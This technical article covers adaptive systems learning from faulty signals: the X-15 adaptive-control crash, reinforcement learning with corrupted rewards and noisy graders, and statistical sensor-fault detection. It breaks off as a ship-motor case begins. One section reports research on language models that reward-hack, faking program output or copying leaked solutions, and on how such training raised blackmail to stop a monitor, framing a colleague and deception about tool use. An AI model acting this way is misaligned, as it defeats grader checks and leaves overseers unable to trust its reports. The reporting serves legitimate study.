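The MH-96 kept each gain close to the highest value at which the aircraft remained stable. It looked for the start of a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size. According to the reconstruction by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the system filtered its control signal to keep only frequencies at which instability might occur, then calculated

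s = |filtered signal| − threshold

It lowered the gain when s was positive and raised it when s was negative, so this gain, unlike the robot's, could move in both directions.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights. Pilots rated the adaptive system about as highly as the fixed-gain version in most phases, and better in thin air. Failures of electronic parts usually went unnoticed in flight, partly because the changing gain compensated for them, so adaptation helped the pilot but also hid faults.

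Bad signals could move the gain either way. Electrical noise could lower it because noise contains some of the frequencies that the system used to detect instability. In one case, control became so poor that the pilot switched to manual operation of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. Large, slow signals pushed the electronics to their limits, which hid the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose past the stable value. NASA describes two flights on which this left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

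On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 with a new experiment in its right wingtip. The table follows the timeline that Barshi, Statler and Orr compiled in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the aircraft at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the experiment's motor begins to arc and disturbs the electrical system |
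| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | A planned rocking of the wings goes too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control reports a peak of about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes manual control of the steering rockets |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
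| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, moving the control surfaces to their limits at 26° per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams died in the accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only loss of crew in an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

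### Two explanations of the accident

Dydek and colleagues simulated one possible cause, modeling the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading about 15° off, left its planned path near the peak, and entered a spin. A limit cycle appeared in the adaptive gains. The researchers concluded that the loss had changed the aircraft so much that the MH-96 could not control it with any gain available to it.

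The simulation shows that such a loss could lead to a similar crash, but not that it happened. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data from the accident and worked from a sequence based on radio transcripts. In their simulation, the wings didn't rock too far and the aircraft never recovered from the spin, while Adams's did. They also claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with a modern adaptive controller, but testing one assumed failure can't support so broad a claim. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, are more cautious when they ask how the events "might have led" to the crash.

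*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), a later NASA study, describes a longer chain of failures. It used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the adaptive system to examine how faults in the electrical supply, flight controls and instruments affected the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. In this account, arcing in untested equipment started the accident, and Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted. His main attitude display had two modes, and his actions suggest that he read it as if it were in the other mode.

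Barshi and colleagues nonetheless attribute the aircraft's break-up to loads from the adaptive system's limit cycle, and list the system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. Adams apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. Orr told NASA (2015) that engineers had considered the limit cycle harmless on its own, and that it became fatal in combination with the other problems.

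The two explanations differ most on what the disturbance did. Dydek and colleagues model it as a weakened control surface, a change in the aircraft. In the NASA analyses, it is an electrical fault that affected several systems at once, which better fits the erratic telemetry and warning lights. The NASA account has the stronger evidence, because the 80% loss on one side is an assumption chosen for the simulation.

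On either account, the accident resembles learning from bad signals but is not a clear example of it. Electrical noise reached the aircraft's systems, and such noise could make the MH-96 set its gain wrongly. But it tended to lower the gain, whereas the fatal oscillation is typical of a gain that is too high. The oscillation also began 44 seconds after the disturbance had ended, as the aircraft fell into denser air. NASA had seen the gain stay at its maximum during earlier descents, because slack in the mechanical controls delayed the oscillation that would have lowered the gain. A gain that suited thin air and fell too late is therefore a more likely cause than a gain learned from the noise.

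## Reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards and observations

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error what to do. The state is the agent's actual situation, and the observation is what its sensors report about that state. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which measures how well it did. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

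A supervised learner, such as the apple classifier, encounters a fault as often as the fault occurs, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's actions determine what it encounters. If a fault inflates the reward in one place, training makes the agent go there more often, so it encounters the fault more often.

### One faulty room

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a house with ten rooms. It picks a room, cleans it, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 from a sensor that measures the dirt collected. Each room always yields the same reward. The best room yields 0.9, the second best 0.8, seven others average 0.4, and the bathroom yields 0.1. Then steam makes the sensor read 1 whenever the robot is in the bathroom.

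The robot stores an estimate for each room and moves it 10% of the way towards each new reward. It picks the room with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random room otherwise. This is a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method whose general form also counts the rewards an action leads to later. Once the bathroom has the highest estimate, the robot picks it 91% of the time.

| | Average reward according to the sensor | Average dirt really collected |
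|---|---|---|
| Working sensor, learning robot | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Faulty sensor, rooms in fixed rotation | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Faulty sensor, learning robot | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The learning robot collects the least dirt but has the best reward record. An owner who looked only at the rewards would conclude that the robot had improved.

A fault that makes the sensor read too low does less damage at first, but its effects last longer after the repair. If the sensor reads 0 in the best room, the robot switches to the second best, and its average falls only to 0.77. Once the sensor is repaired, a robot that is still in the bathroom needs two correct readings to leave, but a robot that has abandoned the best room returns there only by chance, about once in 100 cleanings. After a long fault, the estimate for that room is near 0 and needs 21 correct readings to pass 0.8, which takes roughly 2,100 cleanings.

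### Why rewards alone can't reveal the fault

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a formal model. One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. They then add a corruption function C:

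r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

Here ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s and r̂(s) is the reward the agent observes. C_s maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1 in the steamy bathroom and leaves rewards unchanged in the other rooms. The researchers measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment.

Their impossibility result is that, if any true reward function and any corruption function might apply, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − ṙ instead of ṙ and the corruption is reversed. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Since the two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, the agent loses in one world whatever it gains in the other. The cleaning robot, for example,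 cannot tell whether the room that reads 0.9 is the dirtiest in the house or almost clean with the sensor upside down.

Allowing every conceivable corruption makes this result unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so they added assumptions that make the task easier:

- Some states may be known to be safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.
- The agent can reach every state and stay there.
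- Good states are plentiful. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states has a true reward below δ.

An ordinary agent can still fail almost completely. With n risky states, of which at least two may be corrupt, there are sets of possible worlds where its worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. For ten risky states that is 0.9, out of a possible 1. The same is true of a more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. Even after seeing every state, this agent favours one of them, and that state is corrupt in some world that fits all its observations. These worst-case results don't show how often either agent would fail in practice.

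### Cross-checking rewards

The difficulty arises because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the agent gets a false reward reading in the bathroom, for example, it can't check that reading against a true one for the bathroom taken from another room.

Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can also learn about states other than the one they are in. A person in the kitchen might tell the robot how much dirt was in the bathroom. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts what the robot learns there. If the robot observes only each room's own reward, and sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). If it instead receives a report on both rooms in each room, and both reports are (0, 1), those must be the true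 rewards, because the reports could only be wrong if both rooms were corrupt.

If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards when it observes each state's reward from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote works because correct reports outnumber wrong ones. With one corrupt state, three states are enough. The researchers prove that the careful agent's average regret goes to zero under these conditions.

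The vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is, as sensor errors often do. But if the person in the kitchen is wrong about the bathroom, she'll give the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues think that occasional careful evaluations by people could meet the conditions. They are more doubtful about agents that infer rewards by watching an expert, because an expert's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

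### Choosing at random among good options

An agent without a second source can limit the damage by optimising less. A quantilising agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. With a threshold of 0.7, the cleaning robot would choose between the bathroom and the two best rooms. It would collect 0.6 on average, far more than 0.14, but would still have a one-in-three chance of ending up in the bathroom. With a working sensor, the same rule would yield 0.85 instead of 0.9.

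The formal bound follows from the same reasoning. If m states pass the threshold, the chance of picking a sound one is at least 1 − q/m, and a sound one yields at least δ. Because good states are plentiful, m is at least (1 − δ) times the number of states N. The best threshold is then 1 − √(q/N), and the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

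Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
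| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile in all three settings, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantilising agents did much better, though their results varied widely from run to run, as they would if each run ended on either a good tile or the corrupt one. With a single goal tile, a random choice between it and the corrupt tile should average about 0.45 at every threshold. Agents with the two higher thresholds averaged far less than that, and the paper doesn't explain why.

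Softmax Q-learning randomises over actions instead of destinations, so it still mostly reaches the corrupt state if most actions lead there. In environments where a quantilising agent can't stay in one state, it has to evaluate every fixed policy first, and the researchers call that version unsuitable for practical use.

### Random errors in the reward

The steam affects the same room every time. Random errors do much less harm. If the errors in the bathroom reading averaged zero, the robot's estimate would stay near 0.1, and the robot would seldom choose that room.

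Large random errors need more care, because one false reward of 1,000 among 100 readings raises their average by 10 but barely moves their median. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) develops a version of Q-learning with a guarantee for this case, in which each reward has a fixed probability ε, below one half, of coming from an arbitrary source. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the guarantee to errors in the observed next state, using a method that updates the stored estimates once per batch instead of after every step. A small error that grows with ε remains, and when only rewards are corrupt, no method could do better in the worst case. Neither guarantee covers the steamy bathroom, where the median is wrong because every reading is.

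When rewards are either 0 or 1, random errors have a simple correction. Most recent work on this concerns language models that train on mathematics or programming problems. The model is the agent, its answer is the action, and a piece of software called a grader or verifier supplies the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a grader by two rates. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁. If R is the reward it gives, the corrected reward is

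(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as with a perfect grader. As ρ₀ + ρ₁ approaches 1, the denominator approaches 0 and the corrected rewards become very noisy. Cai and colleagues also give a version that reweights the updates and needs only ρ₁.

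In the hardest test, the grader rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. A small model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on these rewards without correction. With one correction it averaged 31.2%, and with the other 31.9%. Under a real rule-based grader, the gain was smaller, between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points across four models.

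*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. Theory predicts that random errors only slow learning as long as the grader's two error rates, ρ₀ and ρ₁, sum to less than 1. In one of the studies, a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the grader's verdicts were reversed on 40% of questions, and to 75.9% with a correct grader. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

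### Graders with systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic grading errors. They trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers, where software can check every answer, and then introduced errors into the grader. With a correct grader, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Grader's fault | Effect on true accuracy |
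|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

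According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault, compared with 85.6% under the correct grader. The models learned different habits from the two faults. With "Certainly", they added a polite opening and still did the sum. With "python", they stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote a short program and made up its output.

To predict which of these happens, Egashira and colleagues calculate the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

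C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain t

A* is how many standard deviations an answer's true reward is above or below the average for the same question. Suppose half of all answers are correct, but only 10% of those containing a program are. A correct answer then has A* = 1, a wrong one has A* = −1, and C(t) for programs is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Common patterns led to collapse when C(t) was negative and to an early plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative C(t) usually died out before the model could exploit them, because an agent has to encounter a fault often enough to learn from it, as the robot must with its bathroom.

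The grader that accepted near misses was the fault most like an imprecise instrument. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer fell within its tolerance, so nearly all answers earned the same reward and the models had little left to learn from. When the researchers allowed near misses on only one side of the correct value, either above or below it, the grader made fewer errors at the start, but final accuracy was worse, especially for one of the models. An error that is always in the same direction can shift the agent's answers in that direction. A grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

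Using a correct grader for one step in ten mostly got stalled runs improving again. Preventing collapse required a correct grader on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct arithmetic.

Accidental faults produce similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the grader, a language model, tended to accept standard opening phrases. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were such phrases. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Yet some faulty software tests raised the training reward by 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems, because the model never learned to trigger the fault.

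*Maco-RL* (2026) measures how strongly rewards selected for a fault. In an early training run, reference solutions had accidentally been left in some programming environments, and the model copied them in 12% of all attempts but in 43% of those that earned a reward. Training reinforces rewarded attempts, so copying was about 3.5 times as common among the reinforced attempts as among all attempts. The developers removed the leaked solutions and protected the test files. In a separate task, they tightened a lenient grader that had contributed to repeated collapses, and training then stayed stable for the 100 steps they report.

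### What models learn beyond the faulty task

A model that exploits a grader may also behave differently on unrelated tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and instructions that hinted at ways to pass them anyway. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

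The researchers then put the model in unrelated simulated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Misconduct rose as the model learned to exploit the tests. It didn't rise in training runs where the model never learned to do so, so exploiting the tests seems to matter more than exposure to wrong tests.

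When the instructions described exploiting the tests as acceptable, the model still exploited them, but its misconduct scores were much lower, similar to those of models that never had. The faulty rewards were the same with or without this wording, so the misconduct apparently spread because the model already associated cheating with other bad behaviour. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploitation as harmless didn't reduce misconduct. Its scores after training ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

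The effect is broader in some cases than in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to exploit software tests. The model scored 0% on the main test of misconduct, though its deception about tool use increased during training. Jose and Stastny also mention an outside replication that found no measurable benefit from the changed instructions. These results are weak evidence about a robot with a steamed-up dirt sensor, because its controller has no learned idea of cheating to generalise from.

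### Agents drawn to noise

Some agents receive an extra reward for exploring. This reward is often the agent's error in predicting its next observation, which is meant to lead it to places where it still has something to learn. The same reward also leads the agent to seek out a sensor whose readings are unpredictable.

Suppose the cleaning robot's microphone picks up random static in one room, with a variance of 1. The robot can do no better than predict the average, which leaves a mean squared error of 1 however often it visits. In every other room, the error falls towards 0 as the robot learns. Eventually the static earns more exploration reward than anything else in the house. A stuck sensor has the opposite effect, because its readings are perfectly predictable and earn no exploration reward.

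*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem back to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. The name comes from a thought experiment about an agent stuck in front of a television. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The experiment confirmed that such randomness can be a problem for agents that follow prediction errors.

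One early remedy was to predict only the features of the observation that the agent can affect. This filters out static that appears regardless of the agent's actions, but it fails when the agent can change the channel, because the agent then causes the noise. A loose cable that crackles whenever a robot moves its arm would cause the same failure. Later methods reduced the agent's attraction to noise without removing it. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), two exploration methods gave their highest rewards at the television, and only the one that also factored in how new each surprise was did better than an agent with no exploration reward.

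*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to another old idea, rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. It separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from randomness that it can't. In the room with static, the error stays at 1, so progress is zero and this reward no longer draws the agent there. The same applies to a sensor that has become permanently noisy, but a sensor whose fault kept changing could still give the agent something new to learn each time.

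### Faulty transitions in a world model

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always knows which state it is in, and they left corrupted state information as an open question. Such corruption matters most for agents that learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. These agents plan by trying out actions in the model. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), they can exploit the model's errors to obtain high rewards.

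Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its charging dock and values a reward 10% less for each step it has to wait. It is standing in a doorway, 20 steps from the dock. On 5 of its first 100 passes through this doorway, a faulty position sensor placed it at the dock. The model therefore gives each pass a 5% chance of ending there. Walking to the dock is worth 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. Going back and forth through the doorway is worth V, where

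V = 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95V)

This gives V = 0.31, so the robot paces in the doorway. After the sensor is repaired, each correct pass lowers the estimated chance only a little, so the robot keeps pacing for about 225 more passes before walking to the dock looks better.

If engineers know how often a sensor is wrong, the agent doesn't have to treat each reading as certain. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives each event sensor a sensitivity, the probability of detecting an event that happened, and a specificity, the probability of reporting nothing when it didn't. If the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 95% and the event happens 10% of the time, a detection is correct about 67% of the time. The method keeps both rates fixed, so a fault that changed them would make the calculated probabilities wrong.

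A world model can also help an agent cope with a fault. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), the agent compares each observation with its model's prediction. If the difference suggests a failed sensor, the agent acts on the prediction until the observations become acceptable again. This protects the agent's actions during the fault, but if the agent also trained on those predictions, they would be pseudo-labels with no outside check.

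*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) tested a world model on a real robot arm. The researchers trained the model on normal operation, froze it, and then introduced a 10° offset in the base joint that the joint's own readings didn't show. The system estimated the offset at 10.1° using images from a wrist camera. Correcting for it reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, which is close to the arm's normal accuracy when repeating a movement. Freezing the model probably mattered, because a model that kept training could have learned to treat the offset as normal.

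## Telling a faulty sensor from a changed world

The wrist camera could reveal the 10° offset in the robot arm because its images didn't depend on the faulty joint sensor. Many deployed learners have no independent check like this. When their residuals change, a broken sensor and a changed world may explain the readings alone equally well, even though a broken sensor needs repair and a changed world requires more learning.

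### One residual with two explanations

Suppose a thermometer in a water tank reads z = x + b, where x is the true temperature and b is the thermometer's offset. A model predicts 60 °C and the thermometer reads 65 °C, so the residual is 5 °C.

| Explanation | True temperature x | Offset b | Reading z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water became warmer | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| The sensor failed | 60 | 5 | 65 |
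| Some of each | 62 | 3 | 65 |

If the change lasts, more readings don't help tell a faulty sensor from a changed world, because raising every true temperature by 1 and lowering the offset by 1 leaves every reading the same. Statisticians say that the true temperature x and the offset b are not identifiable from the readings z.

Some faults are easy to recognise. A stuck sensor loses its usual noise, and a full tank can't warm by 5 degrees in a second. For less conspicuous faults, such as offsets and slow drift, the best a system can do is combine the readings with experience of how often faults and real changes occur. If real rises of 5 degrees are nine times as common as sensor faults that produce the same reading, there is a 90% chance that the water is warmer. That probability is right on average, but it can't be used to identify which of the readings are faulty.

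Standard methods for detecting concept drift don't distinguish a faulty sensor from a changed world. Many monitor a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it increases. *TRACE* (2026) objects that they detect a change without locating its origin. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that track a machine's condition, counts sensor degradation as a cause of concept drift, as do Pavan and colleagues. If a degraded sensor sets off the alarm, a system that retrains after every alarm would train on the sensor's error.

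### Duplicate sensors and shared drift

With a second thermometer in the tank, the true temperature cancels out of the difference between the readings:

z₁ − z₂ = b₁ − b₂

If the water is warmer, both sensors read 65 and the difference is 0. If one sensor has failed, one reads 60 and the other 65, but the difference of 5 doesn't show which one is wrong. A third sensor allows a vote. With readings of 60, 60 and 65, the median is 60, while the mean is 61.7.

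Voting fails when most of the sensors have the same error. If two sensors have drifted to 65 and the third correctly reads 60, the median is 65 and the system rejects the only working sensor. Adding more sensors doesn't remove the problem, because n sensors give n readings but there are n + 1 unknowns, the temperature and n offsets. Raising the assumed temperature by 1 and lowering every assumed offset by 1 would still give the same readings. The median relies on the added assumption that most of the offsets are zero.

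Sensors of the same type in the same liquid can easily break this assumption, because the same deposits and corrosion affect them all. Boechat, Moreno and Haramura (2012), in *On-line calibration monitoring system based on data-driven model for oil well sensors*, give this as one reason not to rely on duplicates. Duplicates also take up space and power, which are scarce at the bottom of a well.

Drifts don't have to be identical to go unnoticed for months. Suppose two thermometers drift upwards by 0.10 and 0.12 °C a week, and an alarm sounds when they differ by 0.5 °C. The alarm sounds after 25 weeks, when the sensors already read 2.5 and 3 °C too high. Using two different types of sensor, or replacing the sensors at different times, makes a shared drift less likely.

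### Known relations between different sensors

Analytical redundancy replaces the duplicate with a value calculated from other sensors. Shi (2019), in *Learning to Adapt to Sensor Changes and Failures*, uses weather stations as an example. Relative humidity H (in %) follows from the temperature T and the dew point D (both in °C). With commonly used constants,

H ≈ 100·exp(17.6·D/(243 + D) − 17.6·T/(243 + T))

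At 20 °C with a dew point of 10 °C, the relative humidity should be about 53%. When the weather changes, temperature, dew point and humidity change together, and the formula relating them still holds. If the dew-point sensor drifts to 12 °C, the formula gives 60% while the humidity sensor still reads 53%. This mismatch indicates a fault rather than a change in the weather.

One equation can't identify which of the three sensors is wrong, so Shi's method, joint detection and adaptation, learns many relations from past data:

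1. It gives each relation an error limit, for example one that 95% of past readings satisfied.
2. It checks every relation against the new readings. If an error exceeds its limit, at least one sensor in that relation has probably failed.
3. It finds the smallest set of sensors that includes at least one from every violated relation.
4. It replaces the readings of those sensors with values calculated from the others, using the most accurate relation available.

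Suppose the readings violate both the humidity equation and a relation between the station's thermometer and one at a neighbouring station. A fault in the station's thermometer would explain both violations, while any other explanation needs two faults, so the method identifies that thermometer as faulty. Like the median, this assumes that faults are few and separate. If a failing power supply disturbed both the dew-point sensor and the neighbouring thermometer, the method would wrongly identify the station's thermometer as faulty.

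The error limits also need care, because if each of ten independent relations has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit on good data, at least one will do so 40% of the time.

Shi tested the method on real data with simulated faults. When the method was set to find 90% of the faults, its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) averaged 8.3% higher than the next-best method's on weather data from Austin and 5.2% higher on data from a house. Its replacement values for temperature had a typical error of 0.23 °F, compared with 1.32 °F for readings taken from a nearby station. Wind speed is hard to calculate from the other readings, so the method's error there was 3.8 mph, compared with 5.4 mph for the nearby station.

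The simulated faults were outliers, spikes, stuck values, noise and constant offsets. They did not include slow drift, which Borhani and colleagues list among the most common faults. The scores measure only how well the method found sensor faults, so they don't show how often it would wrongly report a sensor fault after a real change in the relations.

Such changes are the main weakness of analytical redundancy. The humidity formula stays valid because it comes from physics, but a relation learned from one machine may not. If a plant calculates a pump's flow from the motor current, wear in the pump changes the relation and makes a correct flow meter seem faulty.

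Faulty inputs can also distort the calculation. Boechat and colleagues simulated an oil well with four pressure sensors. Their model estimated every pressure by averaging past records, giving the most weight to those most similar to the current readings. When three of the sensors drifted, the monitor raised a false alarm about the fourth. Adding a Kalman filter to estimate the drifts and correct the inputs prevented this false alarm but roughly tripled the model's squared error on good data. The filter couldn't distinguish a bias in the model from drift in a sensor.

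### Reference measurements and maintenance records

A reference measurement gives b directly. If a technician puts the tank's thermometer in a bath known to be at 60 °C and it reads 65 °C, then b is 5. In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) describe a thought experiment in which a model's errors grow after a sensor is replaced. Recalibration reveals an offset in the new sensor, and correcting it returns the errors to their earlier level, so there is no reason to change the model. They argue that the right verdict is "not determined" until someone makes a measurement for which the explanations predict different results. Their proposal is untested, but a system that can return this verdict doesn't have to guess which explanation is correct.

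The reference can be wrong too, and calibration can be expensive. According to Boechat and colleagues, some techniques require shutting down the process, and operators rarely replace failed sensors in oil wells even when they know the data are wrong. Calibration also measures a sensor's error only at that moment. If a sensor was correct in January and reads 2 °C too high in June, the error may have appeared suddenly in May or grown since January. Anyone checking what a model learned in between would have to suspect all five months of data.

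Maintenance records can help distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the process. If the residuals jumped on the day a technician changed the sensor, the sensor is the likely cause. If they jumped when a new heater was installed, the process probably changed. But records can be missing, and a technician may do both jobs in one visit, in which case the timing doesn't show which one caused the jump.

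### CUSUM and the sequential probability ratio test

Before anyone can look for the cause of a small change, a monitor has to detect it in noisy readings. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page described in 1954, adds up small deviations that a limit on single readings would miss. Let r be the residual divided by its normal standard deviation. The software keeps two sums, both starting at 0, and updates them after each reading:

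S⁺ ← max(0, S⁺ + r − k)

S⁻ ← max(0, S⁻ − r − k)

A two-sided CUSUM chart raises an alarm when either of its sums exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up. Bourazas (2026) sets k to half the shift that the engineer most wants to detect (*Statistical Process Control*), so k is commonly 0.5 standard deviations, for detecting a shift of one standard deviation. A smaller k is better for small shifts but slower to react to large ones.

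With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to S⁺ per reading on average, so the alarm takes about ten readings. An alarm that triggers only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean would take about 44.

Engineers choose k and h by the average run length, which SAS, a statistics software company, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long while nothing is wrong and short after a shift. For one sum and a shift of δ, a standard approximation is

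(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

If Δ is 0, this becomes b². With both sums running, k = 0.5 and h = 5, it gives:

| Shift in standard deviations | Average number of readings before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 470 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 |

At one reading an hour, 470 readings take about 20 days. A plant that ran this test on 50 independent sensors would have a false alarm about every nine hours. False alarms also come at irregular intervals. In an example from SigmaXL, another software company, a test with the same allowance has a false alarm every 370 readings on average, but half of the simulated runs had one within 255 readings. These figures assume the noise is independent from one reading to the next, which is often untrue of real residuals.

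CUSUM would also catch the drift that the moving baseline absorbed in the earlier example. The residual there levelled off at 2, below the limit of 3, but S⁺ would pass its threshold of 5 at step 18 if there were no noise. A drift ten times slower leaves a residual of only 0.2. Alarms then come about every 190 readings, compared with every 470 when there is no drift, and an operator could easily mistake the extra alarms for chance.

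The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, that the residual's mean is 0 and that it has shifted by M. Boechat and colleagues use it in this form for an upward shift:

1. After each residual d, calculate (M/σ²)·(d − M/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and add it to a running sum.
2. If the sum reaches ln((1 − β)/α), report a fault.
3. If it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), report normal operation.
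4. Otherwise, wait for the next reading.

Here α is the accepted probability of a false alarm and β that of a missed fault. With their settings of 5% and 10%, the bounds are 2.89 and −2.25. If M and σ are both 1, each reading adds d − 0.5, exactly as in CUSUM. But the CUSUM sum can't fall below 0, so that test never returns a result of "normal".

The 5% applies to each verdict, not each reading. At these settings, the monitor needs about four readings to reach a verdict on a healthy sensor, so a monitor that restarts after every verdict would give a false alarm roughly every 80 readings.

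Neither test identifies a cause. What an alarm means depends on the residual that engineers feed into the test:

| Residual | Possible causes of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Reading minus the model's prediction | Sensor fault, real change or wrong model |
| Difference between duplicate sensors | Fault in one of them, or unequal drift |
| Reading minus a reference measurement | Fault in the sensor or the reference |

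Running the test on the difference between duplicate sensors rules out a real change in the tank as the cause, but detection takes longer. Subtracting one noisy reading from another multiplies the standard deviation by 1.41, so an offset that would take about 10 readings to detect takes about 19.

### Ship motors that suddenly ran cooler

In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2025) had to deal with a real shift of unknown origin. They used a combined 162 years of data from 45 electric motors on 15 ships. For each motor, a model predicted six winding temperatures from the power, speed, torque and cooling conditions, and an alarm sounded if the measured temperatures stayed too far above the predictions.

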